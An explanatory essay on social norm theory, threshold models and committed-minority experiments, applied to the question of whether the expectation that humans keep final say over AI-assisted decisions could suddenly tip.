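# Social tipping points and the norm of human authority over AI

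## What is a social norm, and what does it mean for one to tip?

Social norms are the informal rules that govern behaviour in groups and societies, such as waiting one's turn or returning a favour. Laws often cover the same ground. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and sociologists have studied norms at length, mostly to explain why people obey them rather than why they suddenly change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), researchers still poorly understand why a well-established pattern of behaviour, such as smoking in public without asking permission, sometimes ends without warning.

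A social norm usually barely changes for a long time, then changes almost completely in a short time. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) traces this pattern in the spelling of the Spanish word for "only". Early in the nineteenth century, writers spelled it "solo". Towards the end of that century, "sólo" quickly took over and stayed dominant for almost a hundred years, and in the 2010s usage swung back to "solo". Similarly, Chinese families practised footbinding for centuries and then abandoned it within about thirty years. Plotted over time, the share of people who have adopted the new behaviour tends to form an S-shaped curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again.

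A norm tips when departures from it start to cause further departures, so that the change continues without further outside pressure. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, in *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, describe social tipping as "instances of sudden change that upend social order", which people rarely anticipate and usually understand only afterwards. This possibility now matters for the expectation that humans keep the final say over decisions in which AI systems take part. Whether that expectation could tip depends on what kind of rule it is, and the word "norm" covers several kinds.

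### Bicchieri's definition

The most useful account of social norms for this purpose comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who explains them in terms of preferences and expectations. She developed it in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), and restated it more simply in *Diagnosing Norms*, the first chapter of *Norms in the Wild* (2017).

A preference, in Bicchieri's sense, is what a person would choose, all things considered, which may differ from what they like. A person who loves chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it prefers vanilla. A preference is conditional when it depends on what other people do or think. Bicchieri's example is a mother who beats her child because the parents around her do so and would look down on her if she didn't. She may dislike beating her child but still prefer to do it, given what she expects of her neighbours.

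A person can have two kinds of expectations about others. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others in one's group do. A normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do, so it is a second-order belief, or a belief about other people's beliefs. It can differ from one's own opinion of what is right, and Bicchieri argues that when the two conflict, the normative expectation usually predicts behaviour better. The "others" are the person's reference network, the people whose conduct and approval matter to her in that particular decision. They need not be nearby or numerous.

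With these pieces the definition goes as follows. Take a rule, a type of situation and a population. The rule is a social norm in that population if a sufficiently large number of its members know that the rule applies to such situations, and prefer to conform to it on condition that

- they believe enough others conform (the empirical expectation), and
- they believe enough others expect them to conform (the normative expectation), with some people needing the further belief that those others may punish or reward them.

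Bicchieri calls the people who meet this description conditional followers. They may not be following the rule at a given moment, so a norm can exist while hardly anyone acts on it. Her example comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who lived among the Ik, a people of starving hunter-gatherers. The Ik repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and so create a debt. They were avoiding situations that would trigger the norm of reciprocity instead of breaking it, which makes sense only if the norm still existed.

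The difference between having a norm and following it matters a good deal for tipping. A population can stop following a rule even if no member's values change, because a change in their beliefs about one another is enough.

Bicchieri offers this as a rational reconstruction and does not claim that people consciously check the conditions. Most compliance is automatic. She imagines asking a habitually truthful man whether he would keep telling the truth if he found that everyone else lied. He may well answer that he would be a fool to, and he may never have known this about himself before. So the conditional part of a norm tends to go unnoticed while the conditions hold, even by the people whose preferences are conditional.

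The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one rival account, by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, in which norms are distinctive because they make people accountable to one another, putting them in a position to praise and blame. There is some truth in this, and it is relevant to any practice in which a named person answers for a decision. But Bicchieri's account has an advantage for studying how norms collapse, because it identifies the beliefs that would have to change.

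### Would you still do it if others stopped?

Plenty of regular behaviour looks like norm-following but isn't. We can tell the difference by asking what people would do if others stopped behaving that way, and if others stopped minding whether people did.

| Kind of behaviour | Everyday example | If others stopped doing it | If others stopped minding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | Using an umbrella in the rain | Carry on | Carry on |
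| Descriptive norm | Wearing very high heels because one's circle does | Stop | Carry on |
| Convention | Driving on the right | Switch with them | Carry on |
| Social norm | Waiting in a queue | Probably stop | Be tempted to stop |
| Personal moral conviction | Refusing to kill | Carry on | Carry on |

People follow a custom because it meets a need. Everyone in a cold city expects everyone else to wear a coat in winter, but that expectation doesn't influence anyone's decision to wear one. When Bicchieri taught at Carnegie Mellon University, she saw computer science students crossing the snow in shorts and flip-flops, but she and her colleagues kept their coats on.

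A descriptive norm depends only on empirical expectations. Fashion is the standard example. The follower wants to match the trendsetter, who may not care whether anyone follows. A convention is a descriptive norm in which people want to match each other. Each person does better by doing what the others do, whichever option that is, so hardly anyone has a reason to deviate.

People usually have a reason to break a social norm. Jumping a queue, for example, saves time, and the rule against it holds largely because other people object. When the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent students to cut into lines at ticket counters, people responded with anything from dirty looks to shoves in more than half of the cases.

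Customs and moral convictions have the same answers in the table and differ only in the reasons behind them, which are convenience for customs and principle for convictions. For Bicchieri, whether a rule is a moral one depends on the person who holds it. Fairness may be a social norm for one person and a conviction for her neighbour, and the difference won't show until unfairness becomes common. She concedes that convictions can also give way, since someone living where murder is a daily and accepted event might resist at first and eventually join in.

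Not everyone draws these distinctions. Ye and Zino use "norm" and "convention" interchangeably, on the grounds that both get their value from widespread adoption. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, defines norms as patterns that are self-enforcing within a group, whereas Bicchieri holds that social norms are not self-enforcing as conventions are. Part of this disagreement is verbal, because if avoiding other people's disapproval counts as a benefit, people have an interest in conforming to both norms and conventions. Without that disapproval, however, drivers would still follow the convention of keeping to the right, while a fair number of people would break the norm against jumping the queue. We therefore can't assume that a model or an experiment about conventions also applies to a rule that people are tempted to break.

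### Why a rule can last for decades and then go quickly

Game theorists describe an established norm as an equilibrium, meaning that each person's action is the best reply to what everyone else is doing, so nobody gains by changing alone. Some situations have more than one equilibrium, which makes a flip possible.

*The Rules We Live By* shows how a norm can create a second equilibrium in a game that had only one. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each person gets more by defecting whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

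Now suppose both people are conditional followers of a norm of cooperation. Each ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, being the only defector third, and being the only cooperator last. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria, and which one they end up in depends on what they expect of each other.

How confident a follower needs to be that the other person will cooperate depends on how much the follower values each outcome. Suppose the four outcomes, in that order, have the illustrative values 3, 2, 1 and 0, and p is the probability that the other person cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting is worth p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p, so cooperating is better when p is above one half. A person who minds more about being the only cooperator, and values that outcome at −2, needs p to be above two thirds.

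In a large group, the less anxious of these two people abandons the norm once more than half of the others have, and the more anxious one does so once more than a third have. A person's threshold is the share of others who must switch before he or she does. The group's tipping point is the share of switchers beyond which further switching sustains itself, and it depends on how thresholds are spread among the members. A committed minority consists of people who always follow the alternative, whatever others do, so they can begin a change that no conditional follower would begin. People who hold the old rule as an unconditional conviction have the opposite effect, because they never switch, however many others do.

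Conditional preferences explain the long quiet stretch. Every act of compliance is evidence for the next person that the rule is in force. Someone who would happily live without the rule sees everybody complying and has no reason to go first. But every visible defection lowers the next person's estimate of p. Bicchieri cites experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which players repeated a game much like the one above. Cooperation began high and fell steeply as soon as some players defected, probably because the remaining players had learned something about the others, not because their own tastes had changed. These were laboratory games, so they support the mechanism but are weak evidence of how fast it would work in a profession or a country.

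Whether a norm tips depends on what people believe about others, and those beliefs can change faster than behaviour. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right by government order. The change went smoothly, presumably because nobody wanted to stay on the left once everyone expected others to drive on the right. The miniskirt spread in the 1960s without any such order. Bicchieri suggests that in such cases the perception that enough people have adopted something often matters more than the true number, so a small, loud group or a celebrity may be enough.

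A social norm is harder to change than a convention about which side of the road to drive on. Announcing that others are about to stop complying addresses only the empirical expectation, which is what people expect others to do. People must also stop expecting to be punished if they don't comply, and one expectation can last for some time after the other has weakened.

### The human-authority norm

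The human-authority norm is the shared expectation that a human has the final say over consequential decisions and can overrule an AI system. An employee who must approve whatever a system produces does not have the final say, because they cannot overrule it. Human sign-off, a person's formal approval of an AI system's output before it takes effect, can be a visible form of this authority, but it can also continue after the person has lost the power to refuse.

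Using AI, following its advice and letting it decide are separate things, and only the last breaks the norm. A doctor who has software sharpen a scan or type up notes is using AI. If the software reports a probable tumour and the doctor accepts that reading, she is following its advice. The system has authority only if its reading determines what happens to the patient and no doctor can set it aside. Similarly, a judge who has a system summarise the filings is using AI, and a judge who adopts the sentence it recommends is following its advice. The system has authority only if its own ruling binds the parties and no judge can reverse it.

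It can be hard to tell whether a person or an AI system is making a decision. Suppose an insurance claims handler approves four hundred refusals in a day, all recommended by an AI system. Officially, the handler decided every claim. Whether that is true in practice depends on whose answer takes effect when the two disagree, and on what consequences the handler faces for insisting. A high rate of agreement doesn't settle the question, because a doctor who accepts every AI reading may have checked each one and found it correct. Similarly, even a very large rise in the use of AI is not in itself evidence that the norm is weakening.

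Human authority over AI is a social norm to the extent that doctors, judges and insurers maintain it because they expect their peers to do so and believe that their peers, patients or customers think they should. People may also remain in charge for other reasons. A hospital might keep its doctors in charge only because they still make better diagnoses than the software. In Bicchieri's terms that is a custom, and the hospital would drop it when the software improved, whatever other hospitals did. A judge might have a moral conviction that only a person may rightly send another person to prison. A statute might require a human decision. Most likely all of these reasons are present in different proportions in different places, and only the part of human authority that rests on expectations about others can tip.

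People have unusually little evidence on which to base those expectations. Outsiders can see that a doctor signed a report, but they can rarely see whether she would have overruled the AI system, or whether doctors at the next hospital ever do. Bicchieri discusses a similar difficulty with norms about private conduct, where people infer compliance from its visible consequences and can keep believing that others comply while support for the norm dwindles. She tentatively hypothesizes that such norms may last longer than others because nobody observes compliance directly, but may decay very quickly once the extent of deviance becomes public.

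## How can slow change in individuals produce a sudden change in a group?

People who follow a norm conditionally give it up at different points. One person stops when a few others have stopped, while another holds out until nearly everyone has. Threshold models show how, given these differences, a group's behaviour can stay almost constant while its members slowly become readier to change, and then change almost completely after one more small increase in that readiness.

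### One hundred people in a square

In the best-known model, from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), 100 people in a square are each deciding whether to join a riot. Joining gets safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. So each person has a threshold, which here is the number of people, rather than the share of the group, who must be rioting before that person joins. Suppose one person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

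If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else needs to see at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one demented troublemaker among them.

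So it is risky to infer what people want from what their group does. A threshold isn't an opinion about what is right, either. Granovetter cites interviews by the sociologist David Matza with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think it right to commit crimes or even particularly want to. But a boy who held back once the others had joined in would lose status, so their thresholds for stealing a car were low. (The economist Timur Kuran later built threshold models of people who hide their preferences.)

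Granovetter adapted the idea of a threshold from the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) studied how individual choices about where to live can segregate a city. Households differ in the racial mix they will accept. Each departure changes the mix for those who remain, which may prompt further departures. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling mainly showed that the same group can have several equilibria, while Granovetter asked which one the group reaches if it starts with nobody having acted. Granovetter's approach showed that a slight change in the group can produce a large change in behaviour.

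Neither approach implies that all groups tip at the same percentage. Schelling (1969), in *Models of Segregation*, found that no important discontinuity had to occur at 20% black residents, the share at which people commonly assumed neighbourhoods tipped. *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* later analysed US census data from 1970 to 2000 and found tipping-like departures of white residents in most cities, at minority shares ranging from 5% to 20%.

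### The rule behind the example

Let x(t) be the share of a group that has switched by round t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose thresholds are at or below x. The people who will have switched by the next round are exactly those whose thresholds the current share has reached, so

x(t+1) = F(x(t)).

If 60% of a crowd has joined a riot after two rounds, the share rioting after the third round equals the share of people with thresholds of 60% or less. If F(x) is the share of people with thresholds of x or less, the process stops when F(x) = x, because everyone whom that many rioters would persuade has already joined. Mathematicians call such a share a fixed point.

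A group can stay at a fixed point only if the fixed point is stable. Suppose an extra 1% of the group switches for no particular reason. If this leads less than another 1% to switch, the disturbance shrinks and the group returns to where it was. If it leads more than another 1% to switch, the disturbance grows and the group moves away, so the fixed point is unstable. The outcome depends on how many people have thresholds close to the current share.

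A group that can tip typically has two stable fixed points, one where few people have switched and one where nearly everyone has. The unstable fixed point between them is the tipping point. The share of people who have switched falls back to the low stable point if it starts below the tipping point and rises to the high one if it starts above.

### A worked example of drift

Granovetter's example replaces one member of the crowd. With norms, a slow change in everyone is more common. The following figures illustrate such a change and aren't estimates for any real norm.

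Suppose thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.15. The mean starts at 0.40, so the average person switches once 40% of the group has, and about two thirds of people have thresholds between 25% and 55%. The few people with thresholds below zero switch whatever others do. Now suppose the mean falls slowly, and the group settles at each step.

| Mean threshold | Stable share of switchers | Tipping point | Share if the group tips |
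|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.4% | 34% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.35 | 1.2% | 25% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.30 | 4.4% | 13% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.291 | 8% | 8% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.290 | None | None | Nearly 100% |

As the mean falls from 0.40 to about 0.291, the share of switchers rises only from 0.4% to 8%. Someone who recorded only behaviour would see a small minority grow somewhat. Meanwhile, the tipping point falls from 34% to 8%, where it meets the low equilibrium. If the mean falls slightly further, both disappear, and at every share short of nearly 100%, the current switchers persuade more people than have already switched.

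The change is slow at first. Suppose each person switches once a certain share of the group has, and the mean of these thresholds drops from 30% to 29% in one step, while 4.4% of the group has switched. The share who have switched takes about 38 rounds to reach 10%, and spends 23 of them between 7% and 9%, because very few more people switch in each of those rounds. It reaches 19% after 46 rounds and almost 100% after 50. A round is the time people take to notice what others are doing and respond, which could be an afternoon in a crowd or years in a profession.

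Nobody in this example suddenly changed their mind, and the last small fall in the mean was no different from the earlier ones, so no special event caused the collapse. Granovetter found a similar jump when he held the mean at 25 people out of 100 and made the crowd more varied. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the number of rioters increased gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100. So a group can also tip because its members become less alike, even if they are no readier to act on average.

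### Why doesn't the group simply go back?

Suppose the mean threshold now rises again, and people who have switched will switch back if the share of switchers falls below their own threshold. When the mean is back at 0.40, where the example began, the old behaviour does not return, because almost everyone has switched and that share is above almost everyone's threshold.

Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the high equilibrium disappears only when the mean rises above 1 minus 0.291, or about 0.71. The share of switchers slips to about 92% by that point, then falls to almost nothing. The mean had to fall by 0.11 to destroy the old behaviour but must then rise by 0.42 to restore it. Needing a larger shift to undo a change than to cause it is called hysteresis.

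For any mean threshold between 0.291 and 0.71, either behaviour can sustain itself. Two organisations whose members have the same thresholds could therefore behave in opposite ways, only because thresholds in one of them were once lower.

All of this assumes that people can go back. In the simplest version of Granovetter's model, nobody who joins the riot leaves it. He also considered crowds that people can leave, where departures may set off more departures. He called this a "reverse bandwagon".

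### When is the change gradual?

Groups don't always jump. In the worked example, the jump occurs because so many people have similar thresholds. When the standard deviation of the thresholds is above about 0.40, an extra 1% of switchers never persuades a further 1%, so there is only one equilibrium for each mean. With a standard deviation of 0.50, for instance, the share of switchers rises gradually from 12% to 88% as the mean falls from 0.71 to 0.29, and would fall back through the same values if the mean rose again. Many people in such a group have thresholds below 0 or above 1, so their choices don't depend on others at all.

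People who will never switch can have the same effect, but it takes a lot of them. A moderate number limits how far a collapse goes but does little to prevent it. If a fifth of the group in the worked example held the old rule as an unconditional conviction, the jump would still happen, but it would come when the mean among everyone else fell to about 0.27 rather than 0.291, and it would stop at 80% of the group. The jump disappears only when such people make up more than about 62% of the group.

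Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, map out which distributions produce a jump. They start with a seed, a share of people who are active from the beginning, and give everyone else a threshold from the Beta family, a flexible set of curves between 0 and 1. When most thresholds lie in the middle and few near either end, the outcome can jump. For one such curve, their formula gives the following results:

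- a seed of 5% ends with 6% of the group active
- a seed of 10% ends with 17%
- a seed of 11% ends with 22%
- any seed above one ninth, or about 11.1%, ends with everyone.

If the number of people at each threshold instead rises steadily from the lowest threshold to the highest, the final share grows smoothly with the seed. In the simplest such case, F(x) = x², seeds of 10%, 25% and 40% lead to final shares of 11%, 33% and 67%, and a seed of 50% leads to 100%. If a great many people wait for practically everybody else, the final share also grows smoothly but never reaches 100%.

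We can learn almost nothing from an average about which of these cases we are in. Two professions could be equally ready, on average, to abandon a rule, yet one would change over decades and the other within a year or two.

### Chance and the size of the group

The calculations above assume a group so large that chance plays no role, but chance matters a lot in small groups. Granovetter imagines a city where each threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common, and where crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of these crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nothing happens. Another 14% contain one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1, so one person riots alone. Crowds from the same city can therefore end in a full riot one week and in nothing the next, under the same circumstances.

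Larger populations are more predictable, except near the critical point. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that the range of seeds with an uncertain outcome shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the population. For the curve whose critical seed is one ninth, their formula for very large populations gives a group of 10,000 a chance of tipping that rises from under 1% to over 99% as the seed goes from about 10.1% to 12.1%. For a million people, the same change happens between 11.0% and 11.2%. Exactly at the critical seed, half of all populations stall with about a quarter of their members active, while in the other half everyone becomes active. The average share of active members is therefore five eighths, which is far from both outcomes.

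Real populations approach this limit very slowly. Ishikawa and Fontanari still found a difference from the limit in simulations with ten million people, and at the critical seed fewer than half of the groups tipped. The reason is much the same as in Granovetter's altered crowd. A small local shortage of people with the right thresholds can stop the process. Even someone who knew every threshold distribution exactly might be unable to predict whether a group close to the critical point would tip.

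That conclusion depends on people following their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people occasionally act too early or too late, with an average error rate of about 3%. They used Granovetter's critical case, with 100 people, a mean threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Only a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation without errors, but all of them did within about 25 rounds when errors were allowed. A few people acting by mistake were enough to carry a cascade across gaps between thresholds where it would otherwise have stopped. Groups of 1,000 reached nearly full participation faster, while groups of ten remained unpredictable.

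Errors also started cascades in groups that had too few instigators to start one without them, and never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded. If this is right, a norm close to its tipping point is less secure than the deterministic model implies. In the drift example, the jump would probably come somewhat before the mean reached 0.291.

Friendships within the crowd can also matter. Suppose 48 people out of 100 are rioting, and an onlooker has a threshold of 50%. He stays out if he gives everyone equal weight. But if he gives friends double weight, and 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd are rioting, the weighted share of rioters is 52.5% and he joins. In Granovetter's simulations, such ties nearly always disrupted the full riot of 100 people, but made little difference to the crowd in which one person rioted.

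### What moves thresholds?

In the drift example, the mean threshold falls by assumption. To know whether something similar happens to a real norm, we would need to know people's thresholds and what changes them, and both are hard to measure. We see someone act when a particular number of others have acted, but not what they would have done at a different number.

Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, got around this by asking people to decide in advance for every case. In their online experiment, 399 participants considered seven "products", each an urn of 40 balls. Participants could adopt a product and draw a ball, earning 300 points if it was blue and nothing if it was orange, or decline and receive a guaranteed 100 points. They said whether they would adopt if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers did, and were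 paid according to their answer for the number who actually adopted. In 93% of cases the answers fitted a threshold, meaning that a participant who would adopt at a given number of adopters would also adopt at any higher number.

When 90% of the balls were visibly blue, people who adopted needed an average of 0.30 of their four peers to go first. This rose to 1.83 when only half were blue, and to 1.59 when 90% of the visible balls were blue but half of all the balls had hidden colours. Thresholds were higher for options that looked worse and for options people knew less about. Hiding the colours also made people depend more on each other. When the odds were good and fully known, 14% of participants changed their decision according to what their peers did, compared with 58% when half the balls were hidden.

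This gives the drift in the worked example a plausible cause. If an alternative to an established practice slowly gets better, or people slowly learn more about it, thresholds should fall even if nobody campaigns for the change. The experiment also suggests that the bell curve is only a convenient assumption. Many participants adopted a product regardless of what their peers did, many never adopted, and people's thresholds for the same product differed considerably. All seven cases included some people with low thresholds, but not always enough for the product to spread. When Lazzaro and colleagues placed the measured thresholds in simulated social networks, the less attractive products hardly spread beyond the two people who started with them.

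There is less evidence that measured thresholds predict what real groups do. Andreoni and colleagues tested a threshold model in the laboratory. Granovetter describes an early field test by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from women's characteristics in 18 villages and used them to predict the outcome in the other five. The threshold model did far better than standard methods when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Granovetter advises caution even about the successful predictions, because some characteristics could not have been measured beforehand.

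No one seems to have measured people's thresholds for abandoning the human-authority norm, which would mean letting an AI system's decision take effect with nobody able to overrule it. More reliable and better understood systems might lower those thresholds, as better and clearer odds did in the experiment. But Lazzaro and colleagues warn that their abstract lotteries involved no pressure to do the right thing, and that their results may not apply to public or morally charged behaviour. A hospital considering whether to give up its doctors' final say has to think about blame as well as whether the system works, and a threshold that depends mostly on blame could stay high long after the system became reliable.

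## How large must a committed minority be to overturn a convention?

We rarely know people's thresholds, so many researchers have studied a simpler situation, in which everyone in a group follows the same convention until a committed minority takes up an alternative. The smallest minority that converts the rest of the group is the critical mass. Estimates range from one person in several hundred to about a third of the group or more. Much of this variation comes from assumptions about how people respond to one another, especially how much weight they give to long experience of the old behaviour compared with a few encounters with the new one.

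### The naming game

Most of these models are about names, which are a clear case of a convention. In the naming game, each person keeps a list of names for some object. Two people meet at random, and the speaker picks a name at random from her list and says it to the listener. If the listener doesn't have that name on his list, he adds it. If he does, they have understood each other, and both delete every other name. Nobody sees the whole group or tries to bring it into agreement, but such groups still settle on a single name.

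To study how a convention ends, modellers start with a group whose members know only the old name, then add committed people who always say the new name and never learn the old one. According to Andrea Baronchelli's primer *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), the new name takes over once committed people make up about 10% of the group. The result comes from Xie and colleagues' *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011).

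Under the update rule, a very large group with 5% of people committed settles into a state in which about 89% still know only the old name, between 5% and 6% know both names, and fewer than 1% have switched entirely to the new name. With 9% committed, these shares are about 74%, 12% and 5%. When the committed share reaches just under 10%, this state disappears and everyone ends up using the new name. The low equilibrium vanished in the same way in the drift example, except that the change came from everyone slowly becoming readier to switch rather than from a growing number of committed people.

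Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, found such thresholds in a wider family of naming games and worked out how long the change takes. Above the threshold, the time until everyone agrees grows with the logarithm of the group's size, so a million people need only about twice as long as a thousand. Below it, a committed minority would still win eventually through an unlikely run of luck, but the time needed grows exponentially with the group's size, and in a large group it would exceed a human lifetime.

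People in the naming game have weak habits. Someone who has used the old name ten thousand times is equally likely to say either name after hearing the new one once, and a single successful conversation with the new name removes the old one from her list. A committed minority of 10% is therefore probably too small to change behaviour that people remember well.

The figure also depends on details of the rule. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), only the listener changes his list after a conversation, and the critical mass falls to about 7%. *The Emergence of Consensus* gives a range of 10% to 40% for versions in which some people are more committed than others. *Network resilience* (2020) describes similar models in which weaker commitment requires a larger minority, and people may become more committed by meeting others who agree with them.

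### Ten groups and a photograph

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested the idea of a critical mass on people. They recruited 194 participants online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two randomly chosen members of a group saw a photograph of a face and each typed a name for it. Both gained $0.10 if the names matched and lost $0.10 if they didn't, although nobody's total could fall below zero. Each participant then saw what their partner had typed, but not who the partner was or what anyone else had done. The photograph stayed the same throughout, and every group soon settled on a name for the face.

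Once all participants, or all but one or two, were using the same name, the researchers' confederates began typing a different one and continued until the end. They used names that had often become conventions in earlier experiments, such as "Mary", so that the new name was no worse than the old. In two of the five trials, the confederates had also helped the group settle on its first name to save time. Each trial compared two groups, one with a committed minority below 25% and one with a minority of 25% or more.

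In the five groups with smaller minorities, on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the final round, and people who tried it tended to go back to the old one. Minorities of 25% to 27% won over between 72% and 100% of the others, and a minority of 31% won over everyone. One successful minority had only one more person than a minority that failed.

This is good evidence that the size of the minority mattered. If size had no effect, the chance that all five successes would fall in the five groups with larger minorities would have been 1 in 252. The evidence for where the threshold lies is much weaker, because no group had a minority between 21%, the largest that failed, and 25%, the smallest that succeeded. In a group of 20, one person is 5%. For games as short as these, Centola and colleagues' model puts the critical mass anywhere between 20% and 30%.

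The results count against the 10% figure, since a minority twice that size failed. Centola and colleagues also note that their number is close to the 30% earlier researchers proposed for women in corporate leadership. This agreement is weak support, because the earlier researchers proposed 30% as a hypothesis and didn't test it by varying the size of the minority.

### How much does memory matter?

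Centola and colleagues explain the gap between 10% and 25% by how people choose a name. In their model, each person remembers the last M names she heard and says the one she heard most often, because it is the most likely to match her next partner's (game theorists call this a best response). Hearing a new name once no longer makes her as likely to say it as the old one.

Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, turned this model into a single equation. Let r be how often people hear the new name, as a share of all the names they hear. Let Φ(r) be the probability that an ordinary person then says it, which is the probability that more than half of her M memories are of the new name. (If exactly half are, she chooses at random.) If a share C of the group is committed, the group can stay where it is only when people say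 the new name exactly as often as they hear it:

r = C + (1 − C)Φ(r).

The critical mass is the value of C above which the only solution left is r = 1, where everyone says the new name.

Suppose people remember the last three names they heard and say whichever is in the majority. Then Φ(r) = 3r² − 2r³. If 10% of the names people hear are new, an ordinary person says the new name less than 3% of the time, so ordinary people add very little to its spread. If 40% are new, she says it 35% of the time. The critical mass is exactly one ninth, or about 11%. This equals the critical seed for one of Ishikawa and Fontanari's threshold curves because the curve is the same function. A person who follows the majority of three memories responds to the share of new names in the same way that the population in their model responds to the share of people who are already active.

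The table shows the critical mass for other memory lengths. The entries for five and six names come from the formula, and the others match the values that Centola and colleagues or Wyse and Foxall report.

| Names a person remembers | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Anything above zero |
| 3 or 4 | 11% |
| 5 or 6 | 17% |
| 11 or 12 | 24% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 100 | About 40% |
| Without limit | Approaches 50% |

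A long memory protects a convention because it averages out chance. If a fifth of what people hear is the new name, someone who remembers three names will quite often have heard it twice, but someone who remembers a hundred will almost never have heard it more than fifty times. When people remember twelve names and the committed minority is 21%, everyone else says the new name only about 2% of the time, but when the minority is 25%, they all end up saying it.

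Small changes in the rule can also matter when memories are short. People with two memories normally give in to a committed minority of any size. But Wyse and Foxall also consider a version in which anyone with one memory of each name adopts whichever name comes next. In that version, which is effectively the naming game in which only the listener changes, the minority must exceed about 7% to overturn the convention. The calculations for the two models agree.

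Centola and colleagues estimated the memory length from earlier experiments on the same website before they ran this one, so 25% was a real prediction. But the estimate is fairly loose. They describe twelve as a lower bound, and memory lengths above ten all predict about 80% of participants' choices, so a longer memory would explain individual choices about as well while implying a larger critical mass. The evidence for a memory of 9 to 13 comes mostly from this experiment's group results, in which minorities of 21% failed and minorities of 25% succeeded, and there were only ten groups.

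### Does the 25% figure apply to anything else?

The 25 percent figure became popular far beyond the study of conventions. Headlines from the lead author and his university included "Tipping point for large-scale social change? Just 25 percent", and the environmental journalist George Monbiot has cited the figure as grounds for hope about climate politics. Özden (2024), in *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, calls the experiment neat but argues it gives very little evidence about issues people care about.

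Özden's most important objection is that nobody was attached to the old name. Participants had been using it for a few minutes and had no reason to prefer it, whereas eating meat or flying on holiday is part of how people live. He cites research that found a tipping point of 50% to 65% for a much simpler choice, between reusable and single-use cups. Centola and colleagues accept that emotional commitment to established behaviour can add resistance, but in their simulations committed minorities could still tip the group when people valued the old name more than the new one.

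Özden also objects that the researchers paid people to coordinate, which he thinks made change easier than it is in real life, where electric cars and meat substitutes often cost more. This objection seems only half right. While most of the group still used the old name, people lost money by switching, so the payments discouraged change until the minority grew large enough. But once everyone had switched, people earned as much with the new name as they had with the old one. Someone who switches to a more expensive product keeps paying more even after everyone else has switched, and the experiment doesn't show how such a change would go.

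Centola and colleagues had warned that 25% isn't a universal value, and that different measurements of the model's parameters would give different predictions. This fairly answers the complaint that no single number could hold for all social issues, but it makes the model less informative. With memories of between 3 and 100 names, the model's critical mass ranges from 11% to 40%, so we can't say much about a real convention until someone has measured how its followers respond to what others do. A longer memory also can't explain a critical mass above 50%, so the result for cups would need another cause.

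Applying the 25% figure to the human-authority norm would be a mistake. The committed minority would consist of organisations that give AI systems the final say whatever other organisations do. We don't know how many years of other hospitals' or courts' practice an organisation takes into account. Defections are also much harder to see than the names that partners typed in the experiment. In Wyse and Foxall's equation, only what people hear counts towards r. If others noticed only half of the defections, a minority would need to be considerably larger to have the same effect, even if every member were fully committed. None of these models includes people who hold to the old behaviour as stubbornly as the minority holds to the new one.

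### Talking in groups

Özden's remaining complaint is that people rarely form their ideas of acceptable behaviour in anonymous pairs, but by talking to family and friends, often several at a time. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, adapted the naming game to such conversations. In the main version of their model, a speaker says a name to a group, and the group can agree on it only if every listener already knows it. Even then, the group agrees only with probability β, and otherwise people keep all the names they know.

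Iacopini and colleagues ran the model on records of face-to-face contact among 327 people at a French high school. When β was about one third, a single committed person, or 0.3% of the group, usually converted everyone. When β was 1, so that people always agreed if they could, one committed person remained in a tiny minority.

People who are slow to agree are easier to convert because agreement mostly helps the majority. Someone who has just picked up the new name will soon be talking to people who all know the old one, and if they always agree when they can, she drops the new name almost at once. If they often fail to agree, she keeps both names and repeats the new one to others. More people then know both names, and more conversations could end with the group settling on the new one. If β is lower still, people hardly ever settle on a name, and in simulations with a committed minority of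 3%, both names survived.

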